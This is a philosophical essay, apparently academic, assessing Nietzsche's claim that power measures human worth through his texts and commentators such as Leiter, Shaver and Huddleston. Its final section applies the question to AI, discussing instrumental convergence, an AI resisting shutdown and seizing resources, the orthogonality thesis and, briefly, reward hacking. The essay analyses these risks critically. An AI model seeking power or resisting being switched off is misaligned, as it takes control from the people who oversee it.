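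A defender can reply that Nietzsche ranks human beings, so we should compare individuals rather than groups. That is reasonable, but it means that the strong man still ranks first after the thirty have tied him up, so winning is no longer evidence of rank. It also makes Napoleon look much less powerful, because most of his power lay in the obedience of hundreds of thousands of soldiers. If their strength counts as his, he was the head of a coalition, and bigger coalitions beat him at Leipzig and Waterloo. If it doesn't, he had only the power of one clever officer.

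Nietzsche himself sometimes measures the strength of groups rather than individuals. He says in section 11 that a legal order should serve only as a means of creating "larger units of strength", and a herd that organises itself is also such a unit.

### Rome against Judea

In section 16 of the *Genealogy*'s First Essay, Nietzsche describes a struggle lasting thousands of years between the values of the nobles and those of the people they oppressed. He calls it "Rome against Judea", where Judea stands for the priestly morality that he thinks Christianity inherited. He says that nobody stronger or nobler than the Romans has ever lived, yet Rome has undoubtedly lost, since even in Rome people now bow down to Jesus, Mary, Peter and Paul. The Renaissance revived the noble ideal for a while, but the Reformation suppressed it again, and the French Revolution brought down the last political nobility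 in Europe. Napoleon then appeared as a solitary exception.

If power is the measure and winning such a struggle shows who has more power, then the victors are the higher type. Nietzsche accepts that they won but denies that they are higher. He could say that the result is provisional, since he thinks the battle is still undecided in places. But then the ranking would change with the date, and the Romans would have been the higher type under Trajan and the lower one after Constantine. So he has to give up the power criterion or deny that the winners had more power.

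Section 12 of the Second Essay of the *Genealogy* makes it hard for Nietzsche to deny that the oppressed were the superior force. He writes there that whatever exists will be put to new purposes "by a force superior to itself", and that every purpose is a sign that a will to power has mastered something less powerful and given it a function. He is discussing bodily organs and the history of punishment, but his account fits the history of the word "good" just as well. The oppressed took a word that the nobles had used of themselves, gave it nearly the opposite meaning, and got the nobles' descendants to use it in the new way.

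Nietzsche makes the denial harder still in section 13 of the First Essay, where lambs blame birds of prey for carrying off lambs. He says it is absurd to expect strength not to express itself as strength, because a quantity of force is nothing more than its driving and acting. If so, a defender can't say that the nobles had a greater strength that never showed itself. He can fairly reply that it did show itself, in their wars and buildings, and that they lost all the same, but he then needs a way to tell who was stronger without looking at who won.

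### Number and cleverness

Nietzsche usually explains the victory of the weak by their far greater numbers and their greater intelligence. In "Anti-Darwin", section 14 of the "Skirmishes" in *Twilight of the Idols*, he says that the struggle for existence is an exception in nature, where abundance and even waste are normal. When the struggle does occur, he thinks the weak regularly win it for these two reasons. The strong don't need intelligence, so they lose it, as Nietzsche thought the Germans were doing under their new empire. By intelligence, or "spirit", he means care, patience, cunning, pretence and great self-control.

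All of these are abilities, and numbers are a source of power too. If the weak have numbers, patience, cunning and self-control, it is hard to say what power they lack. Their self-control is especially awkward for Nietzsche because it means they have strong wills by his own test. Earlier in the same book, in the chapter on the Germans, he says that a strong will is the ability to hold back from reacting, and that people who have to follow every impulse are often exhausted.

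Nietzsche might answer that the weak acquired these abilities only because they needed them. But a boy who took up chess because he was too frail for football is no worse at chess for that. The reason someone acquired a power doesn't affect how much of it he has. If the reason still lowers his rank, then something other than power is deciding his rank. That is most likely health, meaning a constitution so sound that its owner can do without cunning. Health may be a good standard, but many ordinary people, such as shopkeepers, meet it, so it wouldn't by itself set the Superman apart.

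In WP 685, a notebook entry also headed "Anti-Darwin", Nietzsche adds that the strongest natures are weak when they face a majority with organised herd instincts. If we drew our morality from reality, he writes, we would conclude that mediocre people are worth more than exceptional ones, and decadent people more than mediocre ones. He protests against turning reality into morality this way. He is clearly right, but the same protest applies when the strong win. If victory doesn't make the mediocre better, then conquering Italian towns didn't make Cesare Borgia better either.

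WP 685 ends with a concession that damages the power criterion even more. Nietzsche says that a species' growth in power may well be due more to its mediocre members, who are fertile and durable, than to its best ones. Someone who valued the power of the species above everything would then have to side with the mediocre.

Scholars disagree about how much of Darwin's theory Nietzsche accepted. Werner Stegmaier (1987), in *Darwin, Darwinismus, Nietzsche*, argues that he accepted the science and objected only where Darwinists seemed to turn their description of reality into a morality. Dirk Johnson, in a later book on the two men, takes Nietzsche's declared opposition to Darwin at face value. Gregory Moore (2002), in *Nietzsche, Biology and Metaphor*, finds Stegmaier's view odd, since Nietzsche apparently never read a book by Darwin and got his ideas about evolution mostly from biologists who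 doubted natural selection.

Moore has the better case on the science. Nietzsche wrote in 1888 that there were no transitional forms between species, 27 years after workers in a Bavarian quarry had found *Archaeopteryx*, which has a bird's feathers and a reptile's tail. But Stegmaier's point about morality fits WP 685 very well, and it doesn't require Nietzsche to have understood Darwin.

### Giving form and adapting

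The English philosopher Herbert Spencer defined life as the increasingly effective adaptation of an organism to its surroundings. Nietzsche objects in section 12 of the *Second Essay* that adaptation is only "a second-class activity", a capacity for reacting. Spencer, he says in a sentence from that section that Shaver quotes, overlooks the "spontaneous, aggressive, expansive, form-giving forces", which come first. A defender can use this to explain the slaves' victory by arguing that the slaves adapted to being weak well enough to survive, but only the nobles gave the world a form.

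Giving something a form is a way of having power over it, so this reply stays closer to the power criterion than the appeal to health does. But the slaves also gave form to things. The First Essay says their revolt begins when resentment becomes creative and produces values, and nobody else in Nietzsche's history reshaped Europe so thoroughly. To exclude them, Nietzsche has to require that the shaping be spontaneous rather than a response to an enemy. He is then ranking people by where their acts come from, which is difficult because the same act can both respond to something and shape it. A beaver that dams a stream is adapting to its surroundings and also remaking them, and Goethe was reacting to the sentimentality of his century when he disciplined it in himself.

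In the same section, Nietzsche says how he would weigh one person's power against another's. He says that real progress always comes at the expense of many smaller powers, and that if mankind in the mass were sacrificed to a single stronger species of man, "that would be a progress". Suppose the strong man's thirty opponents die so that he can grow from 10 to 12. Their combined strength, including his, falls from 40 to 12, and the highest individual score rises by 2. Nietzsche would call this progress, so he must be counting the highest score. Someone who counted the total would be measuring power just as accurately, but would call it a catastrophe. Nietzsche needs a reason to prefer the highest score, and the obvious one is that he already thinks exceptional people matter more than the rest.

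Nietzsche also tried defining higher organisms by their complexity. According to Gregory Moore, he underlined a passage in which the Swiss botanist Carl Nägeli equated perfection with a more complex structure and a greater division of labour. Nietzsche partly accepted this but added that perfection also requires more power. He was also impressed by the embryologist Wilhelm Roux, who thought that the cells and tissues of a body compete for food and space. In Nietzsche's version, the stronger parts command the weaker ones, and a more complex organism results. By 1888 he was using "higher" to mean "the richest and most complex forms", and saying that such forms perish more easily than simple ones.

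This explains how a higher type could die out and still have been higher. A racing engine is more powerful than a van's engine and wears out much sooner. But the explanation works better for extinct animals than for the Roman nobility, because the weak converted the nobles as well as outlasting them. Complexity is also different from power. Adding a moon dial and a calendar to a watch makes it more complex and more likely to break, but not more powerful, and a customer who only wants to know the time has no reason to think it better.

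### Winning by subtraction

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze made the contrast between active and reactive forces the centre of his interpretation in *Nietzsche and Philosophy* (1962). An active force does everything it can do. A reactive force adapts, obeys or obstructs. Deleuze grants that reactive forces can win, but he says they do so by separating the active force from what it can do, not by combining into a greater force. A slave who triumphs is therefore still a slave, and we can't tell from the result which forces are active. Deleuze thinks Callicles understood this and Socrates didn't.

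Suppose the thirty convince the strong man that using his strength is a sin, instead of attacking him, and he holds back 95 per cent of it. He now fights with a strength of 0.5, and any one of them can beat him, though none of them has become stronger. This fits the slave revolt better than a brawl does, since the nobles in the *Genealogy* don't lose a battle. It also avoids Socrates' argument, because the thirty never have to add their strengths together.

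However, the thirty probably do not have less power than the strong man. In the Bible, Delilah defeats Samson by finding out that his strength depends on his hair and having a man shave it off. This does not make her physically stronger, but she has more power over Samson than the whole Philistine army did. Someone who can get a strong man to give up his strength has power over him in an ordinary sense.

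Deleuze would say that this is power of a worse kind. If so, a person's rank depends on the kind of power, whereas in WP 674 and WP 710 Nietzsche wanted to measure value by the amount. Deleuze also says that reactive forces remain smaller in amount even when they win. To support this he would need a way to measure force independently of results, and neither he nor Nietzsche provides one.

### Selection as a standard

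According to Darwin's theory of natural selection, creatures differ from their parents in small ways, and more are born than can survive. Those that happen to suit their surroundings leave more offspring. This kind of success always depends on the surroundings, so fish in dark caves, where sharper eyes would be useless, tend to lose their eyes over many generations. Success doesn't track strength either, since rats far outnumber lions. By this measure, a shopkeeper with six children and thirty grandchildren is more successful than most of the people Nietzsche admired. Nietzsche and Beethoven left no known children, and Goethe's last grandchild died childless in 1885.

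Nietzsche once thought that biology supported his ranking. In his essay "Schopenhauer as Educator" (1874), he says we can learn from any species of animal or plant that the rarer, stronger and more complex specimens are what matter. Shaver, who rejects the argument, notes that Nietzsche later dropped it. By 1888 Nietzsche held that such specimens perish without raising the level of their species, so he could hardly still claim that they were its purpose.

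Yet Nietzsche still appealed to selection when it suited him. In section 7 of *The Antichrist*, written in the same year as "Anti-Darwin", he complains that pity goes against the law of development, "which is the law of selection", because it preserves what is ripe for destruction. But if selection regularly favours the weak, pity doesn't go against it and may be one of the ways the weak prevail. Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish best and raise the most children.

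Nietzsche may have meant the kind of selection that breeders carry out, since in section 3 of *The Antichrist* he asks which type of human being people should breed. This would remove the contradiction, because a breeder can preserve animals that would die out in the wild. But a pigeon breeder selects for fantails because he already likes them, so selection can't provide the standard for what he should breed.

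Evolution might still help the power criterion indirectly, by discrediting its rivals, but Shaver objects that one such argument, from Delon (2022), applies equally to power. Delon's argument is that evolution would have led us to think suffering bad whether or not it was, so our belief is poor evidence that it is. Shaver replies that if valuing power benefited our ancestors, we would value it whether or not it was good. The argument therefore leaves power no better supported than the avoidance of suffering.

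### What the historical record can test

Historians and biologists can test claims about causes, and Nietzsche makes one about morality. Leiter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes Nietzsche's basic complaint against morality to be that it harms the highest human beings. In a note of 1885, Nietzsche says that we will look in vain for really great men today, and that nothing does more to prevent their rise than what Europeans call morality. Whether this is true doesn't depend on what we think of great men, and we could look for evidence.

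Some of the evidence is against Nietzsche's view that Christianity hinders greatness. Goethe, Beethoven and Napoleon all grew up in Christian Europe, and Nietzsche himself was the son of a Lutheran pastor. He would say that they became great in spite of their surroundings and that there would have been more of them without Christianity. To check this, a historian would have to compare societies with different moralities but similar wealth, population and schooling, which are hard to find. The historian would also have to decide beforehand whom to count as great. Counting conquerors might give a different answer from counting composers, and knowing who won which wars wouldn't help the historian choose between them.

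## Independent standards and how they are defended

An independent standard is a measure of value that we can state and apply without first settling who is more powerful. A historian who asks whether Christianity produced fewer great people needs a measure of greatness before starting the research, and power is only one candidate. Admiration, excellence, the wish to live one's life again, pleasure and compassion all seem to qualify as independent standards. But critics ask Nietzsche who is judging and whether the judges rank highest by their own standard, and his defenders can fairly ask the same about these alternatives.

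### Shared admiration

The philosopher Philippa Foot suggested in 1973 that Nietzsche relies on a reaction most of us have. Leiter quotes her in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on "the interest and admiration which is the common attitude to remarkable men", by which she means people with unusually independent minds and strong wills. She compares this admiration to the way we value art, since we can think a painting splendid without its being useful or virtuous, and we respond to Goethe in much the same way. On her reading, Nietzsche's standard is more than a private taste because nearly everyone shares this admiration, though she doesn't say that some fact makes Goethe higher than other people.

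Most admirers are not remarkable themselves. A shopkeeper who puts a bust of Goethe in his parlour honours Goethe by a standard that ranks the shopkeeper lower, and vanity doesn't easily explain that.

Leiter objects that Nietzsche couldn't have argued this way. In Nietzsche's account of the history of morality, the weak use it to hold down the strong. Telling them that morality is bad for Goethe won't turn them against it, because they want it to harm people like him. Leiter grants that the weak may admire the strong, and thinks this is why they envy them, but he denies that this admiration gives Nietzsche's standpoint any authority over theirs.

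Leiter shows that people can admire someone and still work against him. Their opposition doesn't make their admiration poor evidence of merit. A chess player may admire the combination that has just beaten him, and his praise is better evidence of its quality than praise from the winner's friends.

Shaver, in *Nietzsche on the value of power and pleasure*, agrees with Leiter's conclusion for the simpler reason that we also admire things other than greatness. Someone who admires Goethe may also admire an aunt who brought up six orphans, and admiring Goethe doesn't commit them to ranking her lower. Shaver thinks that Nietzsche takes our admiration for higher types for granted and concentrates on attacking rival goods, such as virtue, knowledge and pleasure. Greatness is the sole remaining good only if all these attacks succeed.

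It also isn't clear that power is what we admire. Few people admire Bismarck's railways as they do *Faust*. Nietzsche would approve of that preference, but if we rank Goethe first because we admire him more, measuring his power adds nothing to the ranking.

### Excellence and the best lives

Perfectionism is the view that the best lives are those that develop human abilities to the highest degree. The philosopher Thomas Hurka reads Nietzsche as a perfectionist with an unusual rule for combining the value of different people's lives, which Hurka calls "maximax". Everyone should aim at "the greatest lifetime value of the single most perfect individual", or of the few most perfect if we can't compare them. This reverses "maximin", the American philosopher John Rawls's rule of judging societies by how well their worst-off members do.

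Suppose we could score lives for excellence out of ten. One town has a Goethe who scores 10 and ninety-nine people who score 1. Another has a hundred people who all score 9. The average is 1.09 in the first town and 9 in the second. Under maximax, the first town is still better, and would be even if the ninety-nine scored 0.

Leiter thinks this describes the structure of Nietzsche's judgements well, provided it isn't taken as a rule Nietzsche expected people to follow. It fits Nietzsche's remark that sacrificing the mass of mankind to one stronger species of man would be progress, but it doesn't justify it. Someone who cares only about excellence could want as much of it as possible, in as many people as possible, and so choose the second town.

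We can judge excellence without asking who is powerful, since a critic can tell good verse from bad without knowing whether the poet had any power. It is harder to decide which excellences should determine a person's rank. Aristotle, himself a philosopher, concluded that the best life is one of philosophical contemplation. He may have been right, but athletes would probably have concluded something else. A formal criterion, such as having a unified project, would avoid this choice, but it would also rank Kant highly, and Nietzsche despised him.

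### Willing one's life again

In section 341 of *The Gay Science*, a demon tells you that you will live your present life again countless times, with nothing new in it. Nietzsche asks whether you would curse the demon or call him a god. Some scholars, including Bernd Magnus, take readiness to welcome the news as Nietzsche's criterion for a life well lived.

Under this test, each person judges only his own life, and the verdict doesn't rank him above anyone else. But Leiter thinks the test is too easy for complacent people and too hard for everyone else. Nietzsche wants people to will the repetition of everything that was and is, so a man who would gladly repeat everything except his first marriage fails. Leiter adds that a Goethe who lived after the Holocaust would have to welcome its repetition.

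Zarathustra himself struggles with the test of willing eternal recurrence. He collapses for seven days, choked by the thought that the small man will recur too. In a passage of *Ecce Homo*, Nietzsche confesses that his own deepest objection to eternal recurrence is his mother and sister. The last man believes he has invented happiness, so he would presumably have no such difficulty and, if we take the test literally, does better than Zarathustra.

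A defender can say that the last man hasn't understood the question, and that a yes counts for more when the person giving it has more suffering to overcome. This repair is sensible, but it ranks people by the resistance they overcome, which is one meaning of "power", so the test is no longer independent of the power criterion.

### Pleasure and Nietzsche's case against it

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good as an end, but believing this doesn't make anyone score well by that standard. A hedonist who worries all day about whether he is enjoying himself will have less pleasure than a cheerful neighbour who has no theory of value. Nietzsche still suspects hedonists of bias, and jokes in *Twilight of the Idols* that only the Englishman strives for happiness. But if comfortable people accept the standard merely because it flatters them, that discredits their testimony, not the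 standard itself, so he needs further arguments against it.

Nietzsche's most famous argument is about suffering. In section 225 of *Beyond Good and Evil* he says that only the discipline of great suffering has so far raised mankind, and in *Ecce Homo* he claims to have thought with unusual clarity during three-day migraines. As Leiter points out, this makes suffering valuable only as a means. Hedonists already accept painful means, such as dental treatment. Leiter also asks why a morality concerned with well-being should interfere with an artist who needs to suffer. He answers on Nietzsche's behalf that a young Goethe, growing up where people constantly call suffering bad, will learn to spend his energy avoiding it. That may well happen, but it would show only that pursuing comfort deprives us of great art, not that pleasure isn't good.

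Shaver examines several more arguments, mostly from the notebooks, and thinks they fail. In WP 291, Nietzsche says that judging an action by the pleasure that accompanies it would be like judging a piece of music by the pleasure it gives. Shaver observes that Nietzsche never explains what would be wrong with judging music that way. English translators have Nietzsche call pleasure an "epiphenomenon", which to philosophers means an effect that has no effects of its own. The German means only that pleasure accompanies something else, and the pleasure that accompanies a walk may still lead someone to walk again. Shaver concedes that Nietzsche does deny that pleasure causes anything in two other notes. But someone who thinks pleasure is good as an end could accept this, because they don't value pleasure for its results.

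In WP 699, Nietzsche argues that pain comes too late to guide us. When he stumbles, he regains his footing before he feels the pain. Shaver replies that other actions may not work like reflexes, and that reflexes don't save people born unable to feel pain. Nietzsche also says in this note that pain is not the opposite of pleasure, so a result about pain may not apply to pleasure.

Nietzsche goes further in *Twilight of the Idols* and says that there are no mental causes at all. Shaver thinks Nietzsche is reporting what he took science to have shown, and that the English biologist Thomas Huxley had made the case much better in 1874. Huxley described frogs that still swam normally after experimenters removed the front parts of their brains. But if feelings don't matter because they do nothing, the feeling of power doesn't matter either, and Nietzsche lists that feeling first when he defines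 the good in *The Antichrist*.

Ivan Soll argues that we don't value power without the feeling of it, and it is hard to envy an emperor who has been unconscious for his whole reign. Shaver finds this controversial because of the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any pleasant experiences he wanted. Some people say they would refuse to use it, so they seem to value something besides how life feels. This is a better argument against hedonism than any of Nietzsche's, because it doesn't assume that greatness is what matters. But the people who refuse may want real friends or the truth rather than power.

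*Fugitive Pleasure and the Meaningful Life* defends the milder claim that people without higher values are capable only of "a fugitive and defective form of happiness". A hedonist can agree and adopt some higher values to gain a better form of happiness.

### Whether any standard is privileged

On Leiter's reading, Nietzsche holds that no standard is privileged, including his own. Zarathustra lists "high and low" among the names of values, next to "good and evil", and Leiter infers that "Goethe is a higher type" is not a plain fact like "Goethe is taller than average". Leiter thinks that if someone admitted that morality prevents mankind from reaching its highest splendour and added, "So much the better for morality!", Nietzsche could only conclude that this person didn't share his taste.

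If this is right, circularity is not a fault peculiar to Nietzsche, since hedonists and Christians have no independent justification for their standards either. But that gives a critic no reason to change his mind about Goethe.

Huddleston, in *Nietzsche's Meta-axiology*, argues that the texts don't force this reading on us. He distinguishes the values people happen to hold from genuine values, which get something right. When Nietzsche writes that nature is always value-less, he may mean only that nobody's ideals existed before people did, just as money and museums didn't. Leiter (2015), in *Huddleston on "Nietzsche's Meta-Axiology"*, calls this a "somewhat desperate shifting of the burden of proof", because nothing in the passage limits it to the values people hold. Leiter seems right about that. Huddleston's second defence is that values people create might still be genuine. A parallel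 is the idea in Plato's *Euthyphro* that the gods make a thing pious by loving it, and that it is then pious for everybody, not just for the gods.

Leiter and Huddleston also disagree about taste. Nietzsche says that our taste, and no longer our reasons, is now decisive against Christianity. Leiter takes this as a sign of anti-realism, while Huddleston doubts that someone as snobbish as Nietzsche thought the rabble's taste was as good as his own. Leiter replies that one taste can be better than another without being more accurate, for example because it is a mark of nobility or helps genius flourish. But only a reader who already cares about nobility and genius will count these as advantages.

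In section 345 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche calls it childish to infer from the moral differences between nations that no morality is binding. Huddleston takes this as evidence that Nietzsche rejected sceptical arguments from disagreement. Leiter answers that the argument he finds in Nietzsche is about disagreement among great philosophers, not among nations. Huddleston's best evidence is section 9 of *The Antichrist*, where Nietzsche says that theologians see everything from a faulty perspective and have stood value judgements on their heads. That charge is hard to make sense of unless some value judgements are correct.

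Huddleston objects that, on the sceptical reading, the masses who live by Christian values are not mistaken. Leiter says they are mistaken about many things, including free will and their own motives, and that value judgements are no worse for lacking the support of "reality" or "God".

I would not expect the texts to settle this, and Huddleston himself doubts that Nietzsche had a worked-out theory.

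Either way, the power criterion gains little support. If Nietzsche took his values to be genuine, he needs to give his readers a reason to agree, and Huddleston doesn't supply one. Huddleston also thinks the published books point to several kinds of value, not just power.

Silk (2014), in *Nietzschean Constructivism*, tries to show how Nietzsche can treat values as real without locating them in nature. On his reading, facts about value exist, but they depend on the attitudes of the "new philosophers", the free spirits whom Nietzsche calls on to create values. They respect the sciences, have faced the history of their own values and have looked at life from many sides. Their attitudes also determine what is valuable for everyone else. Moderation and hard work, for example, are good for a shopkeeper because the new philosophers would value them for someone in that position.

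This turns the judge-and-party objection into a theory of value, in which the higher type's judgements are correct because the higher type makes them. Silk treats it as basic that the new philosophers' attitudes count. He doesn't trace this to some quality that is valuable independently of those attitudes, and he doesn't think we should expect an explanation. The view is consistent, but the shopkeeper will ask how to recognise these people without already sharing their values. Silk's evidence that he has the right group is that we approve of their intellectual discipline, which again relies on shared admiration. He also admits that the new philosophers may disagree with one another, and that, in a sense, there are no values until they exist.

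### Debunking

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Nietzsche is fond of these arguments. In WP 254 he says that when we discover the shameful origin of a value, we feel that it is worth less. In *Twilight of the Idols* he says that English moralists who think they know good and evil by intuition are only feeling the effects of Christianity's long rule. Shaver suggests that Nietzsche could have tried the same kind of argument on pleasure.

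But as Shaver replied to Delon, the evolutionary version of the argument counts just as much against the belief that power is good. In Nietzsche's own history, the nobles praised power because they had it. On Leiter's reading, Nietzsche explains all moral judgements by facts about the bodies and drives of the people who make them, and it is hard to see why the praise of power should be exempt.

Huddleston notes that such explanations may justify humility or agnosticism about our values without showing that no values are genuine. An accountant who would have reported a profit whatever the books showed may still work for a profitable firm, but we can't rely on his report. Debunking therefore removes some of the evidence for both pleasure and power, without favoring either. To use it against pleasure alone, Nietzsche would have to show that belief in the value of pleasure has a less reliable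 origin than belief in the value of power.

### An egalitarian ethic of power

Power needn't be a standard that favours the strong. *Can Nietzsche's Noble be Moral and Just?* argues that an ethic founded on power is compatible with equality and even favours it, though Nietzsche would not have agreed. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Power is primarily the ability to act, so one person can gain it without another losing it.
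2. Nobles who needed inferiors in order to think well of themselves would be defining themselves against other people, which is what Nietzsche says slaves do.
3. Slave morality grows out of oppression.
4. So nobles who want to protect their own values have a reason to end the oppression.

Equality of this kind would be like equal pay, which doesn't require anyone to take a cut.

Step 1 is true of many abilities. One person can learn Greek without making anyone else worse at it. But only one person at a time can command an army, and much of what Nietzsche admired in Napoleon was of that kind. Step 2 identifies a real difficulty for Nietzsche, since he describes his nobles as spontaneously happy but also says that they created their values out of a feeling of distance from the people below them. Step 4 depends on whether equality would cure resentment. It might not, because people often resent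 a slightly richer neighbour more than a distant king.

This ethic avoids the judge-and-party objection because the shopkeeper's power matters as much as the commander's. But, like the repaired version of Mill's proof, it doesn't rank one man above the other.

### Compassion judged by the compassionate

Defenders of Nietzsche can reply that compassion is as circular a standard as power, because compassionate people judge by it and rank themselves highest. This reply refutes any claim that the nurse is the higher human being because she is compassionate.

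But the usual defence of compassion starts with the patient's pain rather than the nurse's rank. A man with a kidney stone thinks his pain is bad, whether or not he has ever been kind to anyone, and the commander would think the same if the kidney stone were his. So uncompassionate people also accept, at least in their own case, that pain is bad for the person who has it, which is the claim compassion rests on. Even Nietzsche, as Leiter reads him, doesn't hold that suffering is good in itself.

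The doubtful step is from the claim that one's own pain matters to the claim that other people's pain does too. The commander may say that his pain matters and a private's doesn't, but he then has to name a relevant difference between them. If he names his superior power, he assumes what he was trying to show. If he says only that he cares more about himself, he has described a preference rather than a measure of value.

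Some people who speak for compassion stand to gain from it. A bad-tempered patient ranks low by the standard of compassion but benefits if nurses live by it, so his support proves little. Support from a healthy commander who never expects to need a nurse would be better evidence. But even that would be support for relieving pain, which doesn't imply that the nurse ranks above Goethe.

### Independence without a view from nowhere

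Nietzsche denies that anyone can see things from no perspective. But in section 12 of the Third Essay of the *Genealogy*, a passage that Silk makes central, he says that the more eyes we use to look at a thing, the more complete our "objectivity" about it will be. Similarly, a surveyor can fix the height of a church tower from several points that are all inside the town. An independent standard of value needs only several perspectives of this kind, and there are at least three ways to check for such a standard.

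One way to defend a standard is to ask whether people who lose by its verdict still accept it, as the clockmaker does. Their agreement is weaker evidence if somebody trained them to give it. Nietzsche thinks this has happened to gifted people who accept a morality that harms them. A Christian could instead argue that a nobleman who gives up his estates is strong evidence for Christianity, and that the shopkeeper with the bust of Goethe is merely repeating what he learned at school. Each side can explain away the other's best evidence in this way, so we need to know how the losers came to agree.

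Another check is to reverse the roles by asking the commander whether he would still think power the measure of a human being if he and the nurse traded places. Rawls used a similar idea when he asked what rules people would choose for a society without knowing their position in it. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a given town would expect a score of 1.09 in the first town and 9 in the second, and would probably choose the second.

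A follower of Nietzsche might still choose the first, because he would rather be nobody in a town with a Goethe than do well in a town without one. In "Schopenhauer as Educator", Nietzsche tells young readers that their lives gain the highest value when they live for the benefit of the rarest specimens. Someone who sincerely accepts this passes the test. So would a fanatic who would want to be executed himself if he turned out to belong to the wrong race. The test can show that a view doesn't depend on its holder's position, but not that the view is right.

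The remaining check is whether separate considerations lead to the same answer. In the earlier example, one clockmaker's choice of power raised its chance of being the correct standard to 60 per cent. A second, equally reliable clockmaker who independently reaches the same answer raises it to about 69 per cent, and a third to about 77 per cent. If the second and third only copied the first, the chance stays at 60 per cent. Likewise, ten arguments for power that all rely on our admiration for Napoleon support it about as much as one such argument does.

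The modest claim that it is bad to be helpless does well on all three checks. Prisoners, patients and defeated generals accept it, and so do people who have never been helpless and don't expect to be. They would accept it whether they were prisoners or jailers, and their reasons range from fear of pain to the wish to finish a piece of work. This supports the view that everyone is better off with some power over his own life. There is no comparable agreement that the most powerful person is the highest.

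## Whether a more powerful AI system is a worthier one

Nietzsche compares human beings with one another, or with states that human beings run. When a person becomes powerful, we can usually guess at some of the qualities behind it, such as ambition, patience or indifference to criticism, and decide whether we admire them. We can guess much less about an AI system, which need not share any human fear, pleasure or vanity. If one came to control more factories, money and computers than any person ever has, the power criterion would rank it very high, perhaps above Goethe. Whether that ranking is reasonable depends partly on what we could infer about the system's values from its power.

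### Power as a means

An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means. Some means are useful for nearly every end, and the instrumental convergence argument applies this idea to machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", such as a drive to improve themselves, unless someone counteracts these drives. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the idea to the example of a chess robot. If its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is switched off.

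The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual form:

1. Survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources would each help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
2. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
3. So many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, even if their final goals have nothing in common.

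A machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi has a reason to acquire computers and to remove anyone who might switch it off. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources a machine seeks. Bostrom describes an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, as long as it gives up nothing it values by doing so.

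If so, an AI system's accumulation of power reveals little about its final goal. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to want to cure malaria, to make paperclips or to have power for its own sake. In this invented example, it would take over an idle factory 90 per cent of the time with either of the first two goals, and 95 per cent of the time with the third. Seeing it take the factory then raises the chance that it wants power for its own sake from 33 per cent to about 35. We would learn far more about its goal by seeing what it made there.

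How the system got the factory might also tell us something about its values. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. If a system seizes a factory by force, we still don't know what it wants the factory for, but we do know that it gives little weight to the owners, which hardly makes it worthier.

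Nietzsche describes will to power as a more fundamental striving, one that living things don't have for the sake of something else. In Bostrom's argument, an agent pursues power only as far as it serves the agent's final goal. He thinks even the word "drive" is misleading, because it suggests an inner tug that willpower can sometimes resist. Nearly everybody has good reason to file a tax return, he says, but we wouldn't normally say that anyone has a drive to do it.

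The two kinds of striving lead to different choices when an agent can achieve its goal without power. The pi machine would agree to be sealed in a vault where it could calculate safely for ever but affect nothing outside, if it expected to get more decimals that way, whereas a creature that strove above all to grow and master would refuse. The contrast is even sharper if, as Reginster thinks, will to power is a will to overcome resistance, because the machine would much rather find the power stations unguarded. While the machine is still gathering resources, though, an observer might find it hard to distinguish from Nietzsche's amoeba. Bostrom doesn't mention Nietzsche, and his argument doesn't support Nietzsche's claim about life, since it explains why agents would seek power even if none of them valued it for its own sake.

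### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom argues that we can't count on a system clever enough to become very powerful to have good goals. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. For example, a brilliant planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, since a very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis and argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

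A realist about value might object that there are moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand those facts fully. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan extremely well. The reply depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence", and anyone who accepts the reply must also accept that intelligence in this sense is poor evidence of wisdom.

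Francis Heylighen (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that intelligence can't work in the real world unless many values guide it, because any plan has countless possible consequences. An AI making paperclips that tried to list every obstacle to production would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and sunspots, and then how each remedy affected the others. Replacing wood with metal, for example, would keep out termites, but metal can rust. If the AI judged every possibility by its effect on the number of paperclips, it would never finish. This is a version of the frame problem in AI research. Animals avoid it because evolution has given them many separate values that narrow their choices in advance, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry.

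Heylighen thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, avoid the problem in a similar way. They learn from human writing, which contains human values as well as knowledge. If asked to design a paperclip factory, a model won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models. He also thinks a single-minded maximiser would be too inflexible to get far with any of Bostrom's instrumental goals.

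This is a plausible account of how language models come to give sensible answers, but Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones we get by training on human writing. A system needs shortcuts, but they needn't be moral values. Chess programs play superbly without examining every continuation, and their only goal is to win. Heylighen could fairly answer that chess is a closed world, but human writing includes the schemes of swindlers and generals, and a model that has learned which answers people find acceptable could use that knowledge for other ends. Heylighen also grants that systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward sometimes collect it without doing what their designers wanted.

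Even if Heylighen is right, that doesn't support the power criterion. We would have some reason to trust a language model because of the human values it had absorbed, but to decide whether those values were good, we would have to examine them, not the model's power.

### Counting the goals that favour power

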